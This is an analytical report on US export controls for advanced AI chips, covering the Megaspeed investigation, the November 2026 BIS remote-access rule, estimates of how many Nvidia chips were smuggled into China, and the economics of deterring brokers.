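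American and Singaporean officials both describe Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, about a year and a half after she left the register. Singapore's government also called her one of the company's key controllers. That alone is not improper, since a chief executive need not be a director or own shares. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role now. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when the shares it criticises fall), quoted an employee as saying she was "actually still our boss".

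Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, held more than two-thirds of that. Part of the money came from Alibaba. A Financial Times investigation, summarised in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), found that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had made a loan through Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. It also found that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner.

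Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and the loan does not contradict this. A company that wants to rent servers abroad may well lend a supplier the money to buy them, and before November 2026 that could be lawful. But through the loan, a Chinese group had a claim on most of Megaspeed's assets without appearing among its shareholders.

### The missing chips

The suspicion that chips were physically removed rests largely on the gap between two published counts. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and about 86,000 were catalogued at its sites, a difference of about 50,000, or more than a third of the imports. At roughly $35,000 a chip, the price in the Earthmade order of H100 servers, those 50,000 would be worth about $1.75 billion.

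Such a gap can have several innocent explanations. Imports and site counts may have different dates, and servers can sit in crates for months while a data centre waits for power and cooling. A catalogue of sites can be incomplete. A shipment can appear twice in customs records if it enters Singapore and then Malaysia, the route that the companies in Singapore's inquiry used. Megaspeed could also have returned faulty machines or resold some in countries where resale needed no licence.

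A company that could lawfully rent out its chips to Chinese customers would also need a reason to risk smuggling them. Prices inside China were high, and some buyers may have wanted hardware under their own control, particularly if their work was sensitive. This gives a motive for smuggling but is not evidence that it happened.

Indonesian police have since raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty server racks, according to a headline carried in HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The servers may have been removed, or they may not have been installed yet. A list of serial numbers with each server's present location would settle much of this, but when AP asked Megaspeed about the claims, the company did not address specific allegations. It said that media claims about its business "are not supported by verifiable evidence" and that outside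 lawyers were conducting an internal investigation.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, but International Business Times UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* (2026) notes that none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister did say in November 2026 that his ministry had received no evidence of Speedmatrix breaking Malaysian law. The ministry had not opened an investigation.

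### The investigations

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies on their own initiative in February 2025. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that the companies had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so the possible offence was lying in Singapore about the purchase.

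On 24 June 2025 BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and kept her passport. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences relating to the declarations. They returned her passport, gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

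That conclusion covers Alice Huang only. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiries began. The police also needed records from abroad, but their repeated requests for American help with Super Micro brought little, so evidence may be short partly because they could not get access to it. The charges that Singapore brought up to July 2026 concern other businesses, Luxuriate Your Life and three companies in the Aperia group, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026).

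The American investigation began earlier. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened it in 2024 and had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, the month of the end-use check. Justice later took over the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement does not identify any charges or particular items, or explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

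It is also unclear whether Nvidia completely stopped supplying Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He asked whether the ban extended to Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. Neither department had answered.

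Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that was spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

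Jensen Huang said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information. Senators pressed him on a Bloomberg interview of November 2025, in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then Megaspeed had been on the "no sell" list for five months. He replied that Nvidia's own investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had made the "no sell" decision and that he heard of it "sometime later". The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may drop a customer as a precaution during an investigation, but Huang had still publicly reassured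 people about a customer that Nvidia was no longer willing to supply.

### The delay in listing Megaspeed

Unlike Nvidia's decision, an Entity List designation would have bound every seller. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed. "But Commerce has the pen," he added, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*.

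Axios had reported two days earlier that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted the listing because it could worsen trade tensions with China, and that Bessent had challenged him about it in the White House Situation Room. A Commerce spokesperson said no such conversation took place. The claim about Lutnick's motive comes from unnamed people, but Bessent's complaint about the delay is on the record. The delay fits a wider pattern, as Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) calls this the longest such gap in more than a decade.

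Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, together with six companies that an official linked to it, including Speedmatrix and Apex. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and promised to contest it. McGuire thought the listing almost useless. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his objection that BIS had not attached a foreign direct product rule to it, so foreign-made chips could still reach Megaspeed unless other American rules covered them. Other rules do cover the most important chips. BIS still claims jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips worldwide, and four days before the listing it began requiring licences to send them to Singapore and Malaysia. So McGuire may be right that the designation itself added little, but Megaspeed is still not free to buy these chips.

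### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued the remote-access rule as an interim final rule, which took effect at once, before public comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. According to MeriTalk, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. BIS normally writes its own rules, and this exception may reflect the quarrel over Megaspeed.

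Under the central provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips must have a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that rents out more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. As in the older rules, a company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or some 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $27 million at the Earthmade price. Roughly 300 B200s would also reach it.

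*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the provision as covering data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster read it as applying to data centres anywhere. Their reading makes more sense because chips going to China already needed a licence.

BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. An operator must add up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network as if they were one. A supplier also needs a licence if the data centre's customer is, for example, a European firm that trains models for a Chinese company. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt from American controls, but BIS has removed that exemption here. If an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese customers above the threshold, the change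 of use also needs a licence.

The exporter must check the data centre's customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Exporters could previously protect themselves by not asking, but now, if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already in transit have a 30-day allowance. BIS also exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, if the companies involved file an online report. Chinese internet companies do a great deal of this work. But the same chips can train other models, so enforcing the exemption's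 limits depends on someone checking what customers run on them.

A separate rule requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. But buyers that belong to American-headquartered groups are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

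The rest of the rule deals with chip manufacturing and old regulations. Factories must generally presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip, and BIS has narrowed the ways they can show otherwise when the chip's designer is not on its approved or authorised lists. This makes it harder for a barred company to have chips made through an obscure design firm. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule also ended its control on exporting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

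### How far the rule reaches

The rule should stop most new contracts for large-scale open renting. If A201 does serve a Chinese technology giant, any supplier still sending it chips will need a licence because of the customer as well as the country. The country-based licence requirement also helps against the physical removal of chips and other schemes that rely on a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia.

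A Chinese company can still rent several hundred H100s at one site, which is enough for much research and for running finished models. Leading developers train their largest models on clusters many times that size. A company could get more chips by renting below the threshold from several unconnected operators, but it could not easily use them together on one model.

Nominally independent firms are harder to deal with. An exporter has to find out who rents from its buyer and then who owns or controls those tenants, largely from information that the data centre provides. Megaspeed shows how little that might reveal. The register named a Singaporean owner, the woman running the company was not a listed director, and the Chinese group with a claim on its main subsidiary was a lender. The rule covers control as well as ownership, so it could apply to such arrangements, but only after someone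 had discovered them. Singapore's police could summon witnesses and seize a passport, which an exporter's compliance department cannot do, and after a year they still lacked the evidence to charge the woman who ran the company.

Chips already abroad are another weak point. BIS can threaten to cut off an operator's future supplies, which matters to any data centre that wants to expand. The threat means much less to a company like Megaspeed, which Nvidia will no longer supply and which is now on the Entity List. BIS could still pursue it for an unlicensed change of use if the people responsible or their assets were within reach of American authorities.

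China objects to the controls on principle. When American authorities described the Megaspeed case in November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun again complained that Washington was abusing export controls and accused it of interfering in China's technological cooperation with other countries, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*. He said Beijing would take the measures necessary to protect its interests.

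Law firms that advise chip and data-centre companies raise more practical objections. Holland & Knight warns of a significant compliance burden across the supply chain and of immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, who cannot qualify as "authorized" and will be disrupted unless they already have the separate "approved" status. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to question the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. The claim about past conduct may be the most awkward for the firms' clients. An operator in Malaysia that rented most of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024, on the common understanding that this was lawful, must now decide whether to report itself for a violation, even though a court might find that it did not commit one.

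## How many chips get through

Nobody keeps statistics on smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer the total from the cases that come to light. An indictment or a newspaper investigation may reveal how many chips someone diverted from their declared buyer. Reporters can also count the dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal, and ask how much they sell. Almost every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so accurate counts of diversion and resale would be about the same.

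Epoch AI made both counts in April 2026 and combined them. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, and it gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Diverted chips

Epoch AI compiled 12 diversion cases from indictments and press reports, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest involves a college student with six A100s, and the largest is the Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100e.

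Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI's researchers lower the alleged totals. They assume that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case went to China. For Megaspeed, they allow for anything from none to all of the roughly 50,000 missing chips. They subtract roughly another fifth for general reporting errors, then scale the result up because they assume investigators and journalists have found only about a quarter of the trade.

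Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: three-quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: half of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| The ten other cases | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,000 |
| Less a fifth for reporting errors | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25 percent | 612,000 |

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and calculates the total. The median total is 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and 90 percent of the totals fall between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

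Most of that spread comes from the detection rate. If investigators and journalists had found only 10 percent of the trade, the 153,000 H100e in the table would imply a total of 1.53 million. If they had found 80 percent, the total would be 191,000. Those two totals span nearly the whole simulated range.

There is no direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because a chip smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals. That seems right, but a tax authority can audit people in its own country, whereas BIS reportedly cannot investigate inside China. The share of smugglers caught may also differ from the share of chips found. Large schemes may be easier to detect because they involve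 more people and paperwork, so the known cases could be few and still account for most of the smuggled chips.

The report also gives inconsistent ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. With a ceiling of 60 percent, the rough calculation gives at least 255,000 H100e.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, its rounded figure for the allegations. But its model's 90 percent interval starts at 290,000, which implies a slightly more than one in twenty chance that the total is below 300,000. Based on the numbers in the table, the total exceeds 300,000 only if less than about half of the trade has come to light. That is probably the case, but "almost certain" is strong wording when the largest allegations are still unproven.

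The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89 percent of the database. Liaw has pleaded not guilty in the Super Micro case, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Without the Super Micro case, the rough total drops from 612,000 to about 274,000. Without Megaspeed it is about 434,000, and without either it is under 100,000. Because the total is calculated by dividing the known cases by 25 percent, any error in a known case becomes four times as large in the total.

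A newer allegation could push the figure the other way. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the technology publication The Information alleged in November 2026 that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 H100, H200 and A100 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Reuters could not verify this. Megaspeed's known imports up to November 2025 were at least 136,000 chips worth $4.6 billion, so other companies or later purchases would probably have to account for much of the rest.

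If the claim is true, Epoch AI's database is missing more chips than it contains. Adding the missing chips to the database's total and multiplying by four again would overstate the trade. Each discovery leaves fewer chips that could still be hidden, so the detection rate should rise.

### Chips on sale in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Grunewald and Fist (2025) developed the method in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their evidence on dealers came mainly from the press. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and made contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for half or double the number found, because some sellers had no real goods or ran several shops,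 while others did not advertise.

This gave a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high figures gives 1.8 million. For ranges this wide, a sensible midpoint is the square root of the product of the two ends, which gives about 75 dealers each selling 1,560 chips a year.

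75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips a year

Grunewald and Fist estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Their model also includes a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order tens of thousands of chips and send some of them to China. They assigned a 20 percent chance to this route having operated alongside the dealers in 2024, and a further 5 percent to their whole framework being wrong.

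The weak point of the estimate is the number of chips each dealer sells. The two researchers averaged the press reports and got about 200 chips a year per dealer, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell only 15,000 chips a year. They set the rest of the range higher because reporters had heard of single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest dealers may be good at avoiding reporters. This is reasonable, but it makes the total depend heavily on the dealers about whom least is known.

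Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers on one of the sites mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If all the listings had similar stock, they would total almost 100,000 chips. That is stock at one moment, while the estimate of 140,000 is for a year's sales. Some listings were probably fake, and Grunewald and Fist treat them mainly as evidence that a market exists. In October 2023 the same researchers had put the chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 at 50%. That figure is less than a tenth of their later estimate.

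Epoch AI kept their ranges for 2024 but widened the number of dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025, a year when reporters published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times had reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, nearly $400 million of them from one seller, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI then added about a fifth to the total for chips that companies brought in without using dealers a reporter could find. The resulting estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

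### Combining the two counts

Epoch AI averaged simulated totals from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Despite this weighting, the result is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, because both sides include a few very high totals that raise the average.

Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined range starts at 290,000, above the lower ends of both the diversion range (180,000) and the resale range (230,000), because two random draws are seldom both very low. The narrowing is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but here they are partly related, because five of the 12 diversion cases are also in the resale data and both estimates use some of the same newspaper investigations. If dealers exaggerated to reporters, both estimates could be too high. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider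 than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of 452,000 H100e. It started with Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions to compare the estimates in H100e, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
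| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Taken from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The two totals differ partly because they use different assumptions about which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed, and each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk also counted all 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e each, although Grunewald and Fist thought that about a third were weaker A100s.

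The three estimates in the table share sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI's resale model uses their ranges for dealers and volumes. All three depend on the same few investigations by the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times. The only other substantial evidence is in the indictments and the Megaspeed counts. New cases also change the estimates a great deal. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

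### Customs and procurement records

Government trade records can be used to check the estimates without relying on dealers' claims. When goods go from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import of roughly the same value. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison from September 2026 in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers could produce such a gap by misdescribing servers when leaving Malaysia, where the shipments might attract attention, and declaring them properly in China, where they are legal.

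The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 90,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order. That is far fewer than 660,000, but the gap covers only one country and excludes servers sent by other routes. It is also an imperfect measure, because some of the servers may contain no AI chips, and countries often disagree about the value of goods or about where a shipment came from when it has passed through a free-trade zone. Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling on this scale.

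Malaysian customs have stopped very little by comparison. In October 2026 they seized 30 servers the shipper had declared as ordinary electronic goods. Officials did not disclose where the servers were going. Seizures linked to the same suspected network total just over $25 million across at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

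C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for individual transactions. Its September study identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, but C4ADS could document only very small quantities. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty shipments, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, these two routes together would amount to some 500 chips.

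Evidence of the university purchases comes from procurement contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes one in which the state-owned China Academy of Information and Communications Technology bought four A100s for a communications platform. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Other buyers included chips in large orders for many kinds of equipment. These contracts give a good idea of who is buying, but one signed in 2025 doesn't prove that the chips entered China illegally, since China could import A100s lawfully until October 2022.

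The evidence on shipments is more suggestive. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before Washington tightened its controls. Some expensive shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance cost. But Vietnam has facilities for testing chips, so a chip shipped there from Taiwan may be going for testing.

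The third route is opaque ownership, and C4ADS's example is Megaspeed. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and C4ADS says its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. The $4.6 billion covers all of these imports, including chips that inspectors found in Megaspeed's data centres, so it is not comparable with the $15 million of purchases and shipments. Adding the two would make the study look like evidence of billions of dollars of smuggling.

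The documented volumes are much smaller than the modelled ones mainly because of the limits of the records C4ADS could search. Private companies buy most of China's AI chips, and they don't publish procurement contracts as public universities do. Smugglers usually avoid naming a banned chip on a customs form, and C4ADS counted a chip only if the document named it. The contracts it examined also cover little more than six months. The study therefore gives a minimum, which nobody can scale up to a total without knowing what share of transactions appears in such records. It is consistent with the estimate of 660,000 but does little to support it.

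### A third of China's computing power, or 3 percent of the world's

Epoch AI estimates that its figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. If the upper figure of 1.6 million is right, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power but only 7 or 8 percent of the world's.

The share for China depends on what one includes. ChinaTalk tried to count every source, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

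| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

On these figures, smuggled chips are a quarter of the computing power inside China but only about a sixth of what Chinese companies can use. The estimate for renting is very uncertain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million, but even the low end is above the estimate for smuggling. Until November 2026, renting was therefore probably a larger gap in the controls than smuggling, and American law mostly permitted it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays on long-distance connections. It seems to overstate this problem, because the chips that must exchange data constantly during training can all be in the same building in Malaysia.

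H100e totals also don't fully reflect how useful the chips are. Lawfully imported H20s have a low H100e value, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. Smuggled chips would therefore make up a smaller part of China's capacity for that work than of its H100e total. But Chinese-made chips may perform worse than their makers claim, and their software is less mature, which would make smuggled Nvidia chips more important than their share of the total indicates, especially for training.

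### Whether leaky controls still bind

Grunewald and Fist write that smuggling "significantly undermines" American efforts and that the controls "still significantly constrain" Chinese companies. Both can be true, because the controls could lose much of their effect and still leave Chinese companies with far fewer chips than they want.

The licence applications for 3.4 million H200-class chips in about six months are the best evidence that Chinese companies want far more chips than they can smuggle. Those chips have roughly five times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered by the end of 2025. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, and Beijing later held back imports. But even if real demand was a third of the amount requested, lawful sales would quickly have exceeded the total smuggled.

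Chinese manufacturers can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1 to 2 percent of American production. Epoch AI also traced chips through customs records and found that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China made itself. Both the controls and American companies' much higher spending on data centres contributed to this difference.

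DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, often comes up in this argument because its V3 and R1 models were nearly as good as the leading American ones when it released them around the start of 2025. Many commentators took them as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained both on H800s, which it could buy lawfully until October 2023 and which were only slightly slower than the chips available elsewhere. Its founder said in September 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is a good answer about those two models but is less helpful for later ones. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, which relays an AFP report. DeepSeek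 did not respond to a request for comment.

Some critics argue that the controls no longer constrain determined buyers, who can get enough chips anyway. Quartz calls the debate over official exports "largely academic" because the black market is thriving, and notes that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China. These plans don't show how many chips arrived. They also average only about 3,200 chips per site, far fewer than leading American companies use to train their largest models.

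The concentration of smuggled chips matters as much as their number. The American AI company xAI had roughly 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which was enough to compete with the leading developers. If one Chinese company had all the smuggled chips, the controls would have done little to hold it back. But one dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. If such orders are typical, much of the supply is in fairly small clusters. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters harder to keep running. The Super Micro case could be an important exception, because its servers reportedly went to Alibaba, which could combine them on a large scale. Alibaba denies receiving them.

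Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". An opinion piece in CyberScoop contrasts this remark with the later indictments. If he had been right, the controls would have been keeping chips out of China better than most of their supporters believe. His argument that the controls encourage Chinese rivals is also stronger if smuggling is rare, because Chinese buyers then have more reason to turn to Huawei.

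The case that the controls have failed is much stronger for military use. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a business-intelligence company. He found a network of 374 companies and other bodies through which the military continued to acquire A100, H100 and other restricted chips after successive rounds of controls. In his assessment, the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military from getting advanced chips. A military laboratory may need only a few dozen or a few hundred chips for much of its work, and 1 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate would be 6,600 H100e. Even if the authorities stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling, such laboratories could probably still get enough chips, while companies trying to train the largest models would have much more trouble replacing the lost supply.

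## Why inspections and penalties have not deterred the trade

Brokers smuggle AI servers because the servers sell in China for far more than they cost elsewhere. Export controls create much of that difference, just as sanctions raised the fees brokers could charge North Korea. To decide whether the trade is worth the risk, a broker weighs the mark-up against how often he expects to lose a shipment and what else would happen to him if the authorities caught him.

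### The broker's calculation

Suppose a broker buys servers for C and resells them for R. There is a probability p that the authorities seize them on the way, in which case he loses what he paid and also owes a fine, F. His average profit is

(1 − p)(R − C) − p(C + F)

and this is zero when

p = (R − C) / (R + F)

If he expects to lose shipments less often than that, the trade pays on average.

A broker who buys servers for $180 million and resells them for $230 million would break even if he lost about 22 percent of his shipments (50/230) and paid no fine. Grunewald and Fist cite a New York Times report of a smuggler who arranged an order worth $103 million. If those servers cost $50 million, the smuggler would break even, again with no fine, after losing about 51 percent of such shipments (53/103). Smugglers' purchase prices seldom become public, so both examples rest partly on assumed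 figures.

The servers in the Earthmade order cost about $35,000 a chip, and The Information reported a sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At those prices, a broker could lose about 30 percent of the chips and still break even. Mark-ups may have grown since. H200 servers in China cost about three times what they did a year earlier, so a broker who could still buy at the old price would break even after losing about 67 percent. Freight, false paperwork and other brokers' commissions reduce all these percentages.

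Actual losses seem to be much lower. At $35,000 each, the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's central estimate would have cost about $23 billion. The seizures and blocked shipments described earlier for which officials gave a value total less than $200 million, which is under 1 percent of that estimate and about 2 percent of the low end of Epoch AI's range. Officials may not announce every seizure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives a total of 232 seizures, covering goods of all kinds. Some brokers also lose far more than average. Hao Global lost roughly two-thirds of its chips, a rate that would make most of the deals above unprofitable.

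### What fines and prison change

David Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the maximum fine is twice the transaction's value or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If BIS always imposed the maximum fine, calculated from the purchase price, the first broker's break-even point would fall from 22 percent to 8 percent and the second's from 51 percent to 26 percent.

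Peters thinks the maximum fine is too low and compared it with the one in the arms export law, which is about $1.2 million per transaction. The difference matters only for small shipments of AI servers, because any shipment worth more than $600,000, or about two H100 servers, already risks a larger fine than that under the present rule.

Collecting the money is harder. Hao Global had almost no assets, and dealers in China are out of reach. Chinese customers also finance many of the purchases, so they bear much of the loss when customs officers seize a shipment. A broker who works on commission with other people's money may lose little except future business. His main risk is then prison, which has the same effect in the formula as a larger F, but only for people whom American authorities can arrest.

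Investigators who catch a broker once can also uncover his earlier shipments, because he may have kept messages and bank records about them. Suppose the second broker completes four deals and loses the fifth. He has made $212 million and lost $50 million, which leaves him $162 million ahead. A maximum fine for the fifth deal alone would still leave him $62 million ahead, but maximum fines for all five would leave him $338 million behind. Finding old shipments can therefore matter more than stopping the latest one, if the authorities can still reach the broker and his money.

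Delay weakens the threat of penalties. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The law gives it five years to bring a case. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that Peters has asked Congress to extend that period to ten years.

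Some AI chip cases have moved faster. Hsu pleaded guilty a year after he began buying chips for Hao Global. The arrest in the Earthmade case came about three years after the first alleged purchases. The Megaspeed investigation, which began in 2024, had produced no charges by early December 2026.

### How an end-use check works

In May 2026, the inspector general's auditors described how BIS carries out a check. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for suspicious transactions and proposes a check. After a supervisor approves it, BIS notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges a visit through the American embassy. The officer looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the user is complying with the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means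 the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or was not at its address.

Officers can check before export whether the buyer is genuine, or look for the goods afterwards. Nearly all checks happen after export. In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,786 checks after export and only 54 before.

Buyers usually know before an inspection which transactions BIS will check, because the letter announcing the visit identifies them, as Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains. Companies can use this notice to find their records, but dishonest ones can also use it to stage the inspection, as the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. BIS would find it hard to arrive unannounced because its officers have no power to search premises in another country.

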